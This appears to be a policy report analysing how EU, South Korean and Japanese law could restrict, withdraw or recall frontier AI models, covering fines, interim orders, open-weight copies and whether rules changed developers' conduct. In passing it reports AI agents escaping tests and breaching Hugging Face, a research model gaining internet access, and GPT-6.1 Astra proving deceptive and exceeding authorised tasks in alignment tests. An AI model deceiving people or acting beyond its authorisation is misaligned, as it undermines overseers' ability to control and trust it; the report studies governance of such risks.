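Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall, but only for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act doesn't define restriction, which in ordinary language covers milder limits. Article 93 uses all three terms for models, so the Commission would have to adapt definitions written for products.

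| Measure | Model served over the internet | Model whose weights people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Developer limits access to approved customers or turns off some features | Developer can limit new downloads only |
| Withdrawal | Developer accepts no new EU customers | Developer removes the official download |
| Recall | Developer also cuts off existing EU customers | Developer can ask people to delete their copies but can't make them |

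Recalling a served model is technically easy, because every request goes through servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Cornelißen cites the US government's June 2026 blocks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as an example of how quickly customers can lose access. The Commission objected at the time that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

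The harder problem is that recalling a model used by 500 companies would also break 500 products built on it, perhaps including some that hospitals depend on. A court reviewing a recall order would probably ask whether a restriction, such as turning off the model's ability to run code, would have been enough.

All three measures also depend on the model being on the market. OpenAI never offered customers the research prototype that it blamed for most of the Hugging Face breach, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw. At most, it could have ordered OpenAI to reduce the risk, for example by isolating its tests better, and only if the Act covers such a model.

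### The grounds for an order

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text of the provision. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign providers
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
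- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The word "request" sounds optional, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The list omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If a developer never tested its model for dangerous abilities, the Commission could fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but it couldn't order the tests under its power to enforce Articles 53 and 54. Before ordering mitigation, the Commission would itself have to evaluate the model. The July 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged.

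The wording on recall doesn't mention a breach or an evaluation, so read literally, it lets the Commission recall any GPAI model when this is necessary and appropriate. A developer would argue that recall, as the most severe measure, can't have weaker conditions than the other measures. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* partly supports the developer, because it presents recall as a way of enforcing providers' obligations. But those obligations include Article 55, so the recital also suggests that the Commission can recall a model whose provider has ignored its systemic-risk duties. A recall based on a documented breach or bad evaluation results would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one based on danger alone.

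### From dialogue to order

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to run all cyberattack tests without an internet connection and let outsiders inspect the setup.

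Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies settle a case by offering commitments, without a formal finding that they broke the law. A settlement can reduce a danger much sooner than a contested case can. But it can also rest on a vague promise, and Christoph warns that companies would then conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear than in competition law, where the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for breaking a promise to offer users a choice of web browsers. The AI Act allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission requested, but it doesn't mention broken commitments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fines, lets the Commission reopen a case if a provider breaks a commitment, but the Commission would still have to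 prove a breach of the Act.

If the dialogue fails, or the Commission skips it, the Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state its exact reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though in an emergency it can act before hearing from the provider. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the order. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so a provider might have to keep its model off the market for years before winning.

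### Urgent orders before a case opens

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a faster option. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and if it finds prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

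The power to issue interim orders comes closest, of all the EU's powers, to stopping a dangerous model before release. If the AI Office learned that a company would publish a model's weights in a week without having done the required risk assessment, an evaluation would take too long, but the missing assessment might be enough for an interim order. But the Office would have to hear about the plan in time, and under the Code the company's model report is due only by the day of release.

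The power is open to legal challenge, because the AI Act doesn't mention interim measures. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add important new powers to it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, grants a similar power in its own text. The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 ruling in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force didn't provide for them. It could also argue that Article 93 of the AI Act already lets it restrict a model. Even if the power is valid, disobeying an interim order isn't on the AI Act's list of punishable acts.

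### EU fines

The fines that back the Commission's demands for information and model access also apply when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for GPAI models or does not comply with a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

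Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and 3 per cent of that is $10.5 billion. Christoph puts Alphabet's maximum fine at more than €9 billion. A fine imposed now would be based on a more recent year, when Alphabet's revenue was higher. The 3 per cent maximum is lower than the 6 per cent allowed under the Digital Services Act and the 4 per cent under EU privacy law.

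An actual fine would probably be well below the maximum. *Article 101* requires the European Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice.

The procedure also takes time. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, and show it the evidence. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

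The Commission has five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Commission can therefore fine a developer long after an incident, but it can stop a model quickly only through an order under Article 93 or an interim measure.

### The Commission's recall warning

On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents, and considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

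No order has followed. If the Commission opens the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc describes, they will determine whether to fine the companies. The Commission can use Article 93 without opening them, but it hasn't carried out the evaluation it needs before it can order either company to mitigate a systemic risk.

The AI Office also prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Three policy organisations and the computer scientist Stuart Russell want the office to use every further step the Act allows, up to removing models from the market and imposing fines, according to Uuk's summary of their open letter.

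Starting with dialogue is reasonable when a company cooperates and the dangerous model is no longer running, as with OpenAI's prototype. It would be a poor way to deal with a model still causing harm. The Commission has not yet shown that it can issue an order within days.

### South Korea's stop and correction orders

According to Shin & Kim, MSIT can enforce the frontier safety duty in Article 32. If an investigation confirms a breach, the ministry can order the company to take the measures needed to stop or correct it. English summaries, such as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, call these orders "suspension or corrective orders".

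The Korean text refers to stopping the *violation*, although the word "suspension" may suggest that MSIT can suspend a service. Under Article 32, a violation is usually a failure to do something, such as assess a risk or submit the results, so the natural way to stop it is to do the missing work. MSIT could argue that offering a high-performance system without any mitigation is itself the violation, and that the company must stop offering it until it complies. That argument isn't absurd, but Korean courts tend to give a narrow reading to powers that restrict a business, and many Korean laws explicitly authorise suspending a business.

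An order also requires a breach. If a developer has reduced a serious danger as far as it can and reported it accurately, MSIT has no clear basis for an order, however dangerous the model remains. The EU's wording on recall could be read to allow an order in that situation.

The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won in three cases: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and disobeying a stop or correction order. Breaching the safety duties in Article 32 is not one of them, so a developer that ignored those duties could be fined for it only after MSIT had investigated, found a breach and issued an order that the developer then disobeyed.

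South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is about $20,000 at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate. Alphabet took in that much revenue about every two seconds in 2024. Its maximum EU fine, based on that year's revenue, is over 500,000 times as large.

Shin & Kim report that the grace period covers corrective orders as well as fines, so it postpones even this. Min quotes the ministry as saying that postponing fines would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

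Min expects meaningful oversight of AI in Korea to come from privacy law instead, and there is some evidence for this. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores on the privacy regulator's recommendation, and restored it in April after changing how it handled personal data. But people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator's concern was personal data, and privacy law would be little help against a model that protected its users' data but explained how to make a nerve agent.

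### The Korean bill on high-risk models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed an amendment to the AI Basic Act. It would let the state designate and manage "high-risk AI models" that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that more powerful models have made new threats real, and that the current law has no dedicated system for managing such models and responding to cyber threats (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

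The proposal would improve Korean law by covering models instead of systems and by selecting them by danger, so it could cover a small distilled model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether it would let the government halt a model depends on what "manage" includes. A power to suspend distribution would fill the largest gap in the Act, but a duty to file more reports would add little to Article 32.

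The bill was one of nine amendments to the Act proposed in about six weeks, several of them meant to reduce the burden on industry. On 7 August, seven were before the National Assembly's science and technology committee, two were still open for public comment, and none had passed. Kim's party doesn't have a majority, so the bill needs support from the governing Democratic Party.

### Japan's limited powers

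Japan's government can give guidance and advice. Under Article 25 of the AI Promotion Act, the AI Strategic Headquarters can also, when it considers this especially necessary, ask any organisation to cooperate, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. A company can refuse without penalty. White & Case adds that the Act requires the government to take legislative measures on AI, which gives it a basis for proposing stricter laws later.

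Other Japanese laws could stop a model in particular circumstances:

- The **privacy law** lets the regulator order a company to stop handling personal data unlawfully. This could interrupt a service that depended on the data.
- The **foreign trade law** requires a licence to export certain sensitive technology. It could keep a Japanese developer from supplying a model abroad, but not an American developer from offering one in Japan.
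- The **Consumer Safety Act** lets the government order a business to make a product or service safer after a serious accident, if no other law provides a remedy. It was meant for hazards that no ministry regulated, such as konjac jellies that had choked people.
- **Cyber defence legislation** passed in 2025 lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces disable servers used in serious cyberattacks. They could interrupt an attack by an AI agent, but the developer could go on selling the model.

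The Consumer Safety Act is the most relevant of these laws because it covers services and fills gaps in other laws. But it responds to accidents that have already hurt consumers, and a terrorist's use of a chatbot isn't a consumer accident in any ordinary sense. None of these laws appears to let a minister block a model on the basis of tests showing it could help someone cause a catastrophe. In an emergency, the government would have to persuade the developer to restrict or withdraw it, or pass a new law.

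### A dangerous model that people have already copied

Suppose a developer outside Europe publishes the weights of a model above the EU and Korean compute thresholds. A month later, researchers find that cheap fine-tuning makes it very good at helping people design pathogens. By then 50,000 people have downloaded it, and copies are circulating on file-sharing networks.

The Commission could test an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, since it could download the weights. It could then order the developer to remove the official download and warn known users. The developer couldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded, and might not be able to withdraw permission to use them, because the Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights.

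The European Commission would find it harder to act against websites and cloud companies, because Article 93 applies to providers. A platform that stores someone else's model, or a company that runs it unchanged for customers, isn't normally the model's provider. National authorities can restrict or recall some high-risk AI systems under Article 83, but this wouldn't cover most products built on the model. Large platforms would probably remove the model if the Commission asked, but smaller ones might not, and other users could upload it again. Users did this in 2024 after the company Runway deleted its copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

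Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If such a model turned out to be dangerous before August 2027, the Commission would find it hard to base an order on a breach of the Act.

As worded, Korea's Article 32 might cover local companies that run the downloaded model, but MSIT's guidelines place the duty mainly on the original developer. A company that disobeyed an order would risk only the small fine. Japan could ask platforms and cloud companies to remove the model.

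Removing the official copy would still help a little, by keeping some casual users from finding the model and making it less convenient to run. It would not affect a determined group that already had a copy. For open weights, an assessment or an interim order before release is therefore far more useful than a recall afterwards.

### Whether a regional ban only moves the danger

Some doubt that Europe can do much to restrain AI by itself. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in September 2026 that Europe would shape the AI race, some members of the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). An EU order doesn't stop a company from training a model in California or selling it in Brazil. If someone there uses it to make a pathogen, the disease can still reach Europe,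 so Europeans would have lost a useful product while remaining exposed to much of the danger.

Supporters of regional action reply that developers want to sell in the EU, which has about 450 million people. A developer usually trains one main model for all its markets, so fixing a fault to stay in the EU may fix it everywhere. In a small example from Italy, the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

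Those changes cost little, however. A developer told to keep its best model off the market for six months while competitors sell theirs might prefer to launch it only outside Europe. It would be more likely to comply if the Commission asked for something specific, such as stronger filters on biology questions, and if European customers brought in a large share of its revenue. The Commission has the least leverage over a developer that releases its models' weights for free and earns little in Europe, and such a developer's models are also the hardest to recall.

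South Korea has some of the same leverage. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had more paying ChatGPT subscribers there than in any other country except the United States. But MSIT can't easily use this leverage because it has no clear power to halt a service.

A developer's home government can do more, because it can stop the company itself, not only its sales in one region. The Commission seems to accept that it needs help from other governments. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur, and that the EU is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Until those talks produce an agreement, the Commission's best use of Article 93 is probably to threaten a withdrawal early enough for the developer to fix the model instead of withdrawing it.

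## Whether the rules have changed what developers do

A law has changed what a frontier developer does if the developer delays a release, adds a safeguard, runs a test or writes a document because of it. The EU's rules have clearly changed what developers write, but there is little public evidence that any of the three laws has changed a model, a test or a release date. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by AI scientists, said it was too early to assess how the EU, Korean and Californian rules would affect companies' practices. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

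### Safety frameworks written for the law

The best evidence is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires.

Much of the wording comes from EU or Californian rules. OpenAI defines loss of control as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", nearly the same definition as the Code's. It adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which comes from California's law. OpenAI reviews its model reports every six months, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk, because of the EU rules.

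The Code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the Code is probably why the subject returned in a new framework a year later. The Code calls for measurable tiers for every systemic risk, but the new framework has none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The version the AI Office receives may contain more.

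Anthropic likewise has one document for legal compliance and another for its own policy. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic says the framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that law probably determined the timing. But harmful manipulation isn't one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, so that part most likely comes from the EU Code.

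Both companies already had something to build on. Developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares each measure in a draft of the Code with the existing practices of more than a dozen companies. Anthropic says the Code's frameworks "build upon" its own policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar pattern in US states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed.

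A law based on existing practice changes little at first. It could still be valuable if it stops companies from abandoning that practice later, but there are signs that they are loosening their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Readers could not have identified 64 per cent of the material changes from the company's own account of the revision by a strict standard, or 30 per cent by a lenient one.

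These figures have limits. Language models did much of the classification, and Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Some of the revisions also predate the EU duties. But the study identifies a gap in the rules, because companies must justify a revision under both the Code and SB 53 but don't have to list every commitment they changed. The AI Office can compare versions because signatories send it each new one, but the public often can't. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers have only its own list of what changed.

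The frameworks were also fairly vague to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

Smaller developers seem to have changed even less. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face still rarely mention the Act explicitly. When they do, they mostly discuss who is responsible for complying and seldom how they comply.

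### Tests, safeguards and releases in Europe

The European Commission says that the AI Office has held compliance dialogues with developers since 2025 "to improve their practices". The Commission doesn't name the developers, the practices or any improvements, perhaps for reasons of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the dialogues led to new tests or only to longer reports.

OpenAI made a similar claim two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, writing in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Most of the testing practices it lists are older than the Code, including system cards, outside red teaming and the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023.

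The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gives some reason to doubt that signing the Code makes a company much safer. Mistral, which has signed the whole Code, came last, and xAI, which has signed its safety chapter, fell from fourth place to seventh. Both received failing grades, as did DeepSeek. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth to fourth. The index is weak evidence, because it reflects one organisation's criteria and came out before the Commission could fine anyone.

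Mistral may also provide the best example of a delay that the Code encouraged. It initially withheld the weights of Large 4 so that outsiders could test the model. However, Mistral is not publicly known to have cited the Code as its reason, and a company that promotes a model for cybersecurity also has a commercial reason to let specialists try it first.

Other late or missing releases in Europe had different causes. In 2024 Apple delayed AI features there because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU the same year and blamed regulatory uncertainty, which mainly concerned privacy law. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties for GPAI models applied. In 2026 European authorities waited months for Mythos 5, but Anthropic was limiting the model to approved organisations, and the US government was also restricting it for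 part of that time.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the *New York Times* reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The two figures probably refer to the same group. The AI Office as a whole is considerably larger.

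The unit's 36 people could read the reports. If ten developers each released three upper-tier models a year, the unit would receive 30 full reports, fewer than one per person, plus the updates. Testing the models would be much harder, because each evaluation needs specialists in biology, cybersecurity or model behaviour, and a developer may release a new version before they finish.

Some members of the European Parliament are dissatisfied with the results so far. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member from Commission President von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Mätzler describes the Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". That probably made companies more willing to share information, but they had little reason to fear consequences if they did too little.

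More staff would not help with every problem. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that the Office could compare companies without telling them what to choose. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Those teams could see decisions that a finished report leaves out, though the EU would first have to find people to staff them.

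### South Korea after the first half-year

The Korean AI Basic Act has led at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, to appoint a Korean representative. Article 32 is not publicly known to have led to any filing, test, safeguard or delay.

Lee's July 2026 paper for the Stimson Center reviews the Act after nearly six months. It describes missed deadlines, unclear definitions and complaints from both sides, but it doesn't describe any change in a frontier developer's conduct. Lee reports criticism that the rules require companies to document their processes but do little to ensure that the resulting systems are safe. Lee recommends phased enforcement with higher fines instead of a longer grace period.

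Before the Act took effect, civil society groups similarly complained that the planned regulation was "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would hurt their competitiveness, according to *S. Korea*, a 2025 article by Sangeun Lee in the newspaper Hankyung. Both complaints may be partly right, because they concern different companies. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, 98 per cent said they weren't ready to comply. A start-up without a lawyer may find the labelling and documentation rules burdensome, while OpenAI has little to fear from the frontier safety duty.

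Korea may not want its developers to slow down. 정 (2026), in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, argues that the country shouldn't do so while it is trying to catch up with the United States and China. The article recommends "safe acceleration", or improving safety and control technology at the same time as performance. If the government follows this approach, better tests would be a more realistic sign of success than delayed releases.

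### Japan and its safety institute

Japan's influence is even harder to trace, because its government mostly asks companies to cooperate. Japanese diplomacy helped bring about the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others filed under the Hiroshima process, but Japan's AI Promotion Act didn't require them.

Anthropic does not credit J-AISI with a new test or safeguard on its transparency page, nor does OpenAI in its July post, although J-AISI's agreement with Anthropic could have led to changes in that company's tests. Anthropic names the British and American institutes and METR among its outside evaluators, and OpenAI names only the British and American institutes as government partners. Neither company says its list is complete, so J-AISI may have contributed without being named.

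X restricted Grok's editing of images of real people in January 2026, the same month Japan's Cabinet Office asked it for better safeguards. Regulators in Britain and several other countries were also pressing X at the time, so little of the change can be attributed to Japan's request.

The Japanese government plans to expand J-AISI towards 200 staff, which would make it more than five times the size of the EU's evaluation unit. J-AISI has no power to make developers hand over a model, but a larger institute could influence them by offering expertise they lack, particularly on how models behave in Japanese.

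### The strongest restraints of 2026

Developers held back in 2026, in some cases more than any of the three laws clearly required. The table lists the main cases, with the reasons the companies gave or the legal basis the government used.

| Restraint | Who decided | Reason or legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Export controls |
| Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | A research model had gained limited internet access |
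| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | OpenAI | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
| Delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run, announced on 30 November | Anthropic | More time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI described its pause in a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In August it had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

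Neither company is publicly known to have attributed any of these decisions to EU, Korean or Japanese law. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's September pause began nine days after the Commission spoke publicly of recalling models, so pressure from the Commission may have contributed. But the research model's internet access explains the timing better.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the EU Code requires. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, both of which are relevant to loss of control. However, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, referred to the company's own standards. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few customers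 want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

The American restrictions were the only restraint in the table imposed by a government. Export controls limit who may have a model, and don't necessarily make it safer for those who do. But the American restrictions took effect while the Commission still had no enforcement powers over GPAI providers and MSIT was generally deferring investigations.

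### Why the cause is hard to establish

Any of several pressures could have made these few companies more careful. In the months before these decisions, their models had broken into other organisations' systems, SB 53 had taken effect and the White House had obtained its own safety pledge.

Researchers also lack a good basis for comparison. GPT-6 Astra has no separate American version that shows what OpenAI would have done without the EU Act. There are too few frontier developers to reliably compare companies that signed the Code with those that didn't, and the more careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

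The Code's successes may also be less visible than its failures. A company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases a model, so it may never have to report on a model that it abandons early because of test results. If it releases a dangerous model, the public may learn about the consequences.

Companies' own explanations are not fully reliable either. A developer writing for European officials has a reason to credit EU law, and one writing for investors may prefer to present a delay as its own choice. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about changes in their practices. Their replies may be better evidence, but the Commission hasn't published them.

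### Whether law makes restraint less costly

A law could change a company's conduct even if the company never mentions it. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and six more weeks of testing would spare each of them €100 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust. If only one delays, it loses €300 million in sales to the other. If both delay, most customers wait, and each loses only €50 million. Without a rule, neither company can afford to delay alone. With a rule that binds both, delaying is worth it for each of them, and both might sincerely describe the extra testing as their own policy. (The figures are invented.)

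Events in September 2026 suggest that companies are more willing to accept a burden when a rival accepts it too. Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its progress at the frontier, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). But no law required these commitments, and Anthropic later delayed its training run without waiting for OpenAI to do the same, so a company can show some restraint even when acting alone.

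The EU Code reduces the competitive disadvantage of some kinds of restraint more than others. Its minimum of 20 business days for most outside tests applies to all the large signatories, so a company that allows that much time need not worry that Google or Microsoft will openly allow less. The Code gives less protection to a company that withholds a model, because each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. A cautious developer can still lose customers to a signatory with a higher limit, or to Chinese developers that haven't signed. Korea's rules can't yet assure companies that their rivals will show the same restraint, because companies have little reason to expect MSIT to punish those that don't. Japan's guidance could do so only if companies trusted one another to follow it.

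Law might also make companies promise less. Breaking a commitment in a voluntary policy has few consequences, but the same commitment in a document for a regulator can become evidence in an enforcement case. Lawyers will therefore tend to keep documents for regulators close to the legal minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their voluntary policies can go further than the law requires, but they can also weaken those policies without changing their compliance documents.
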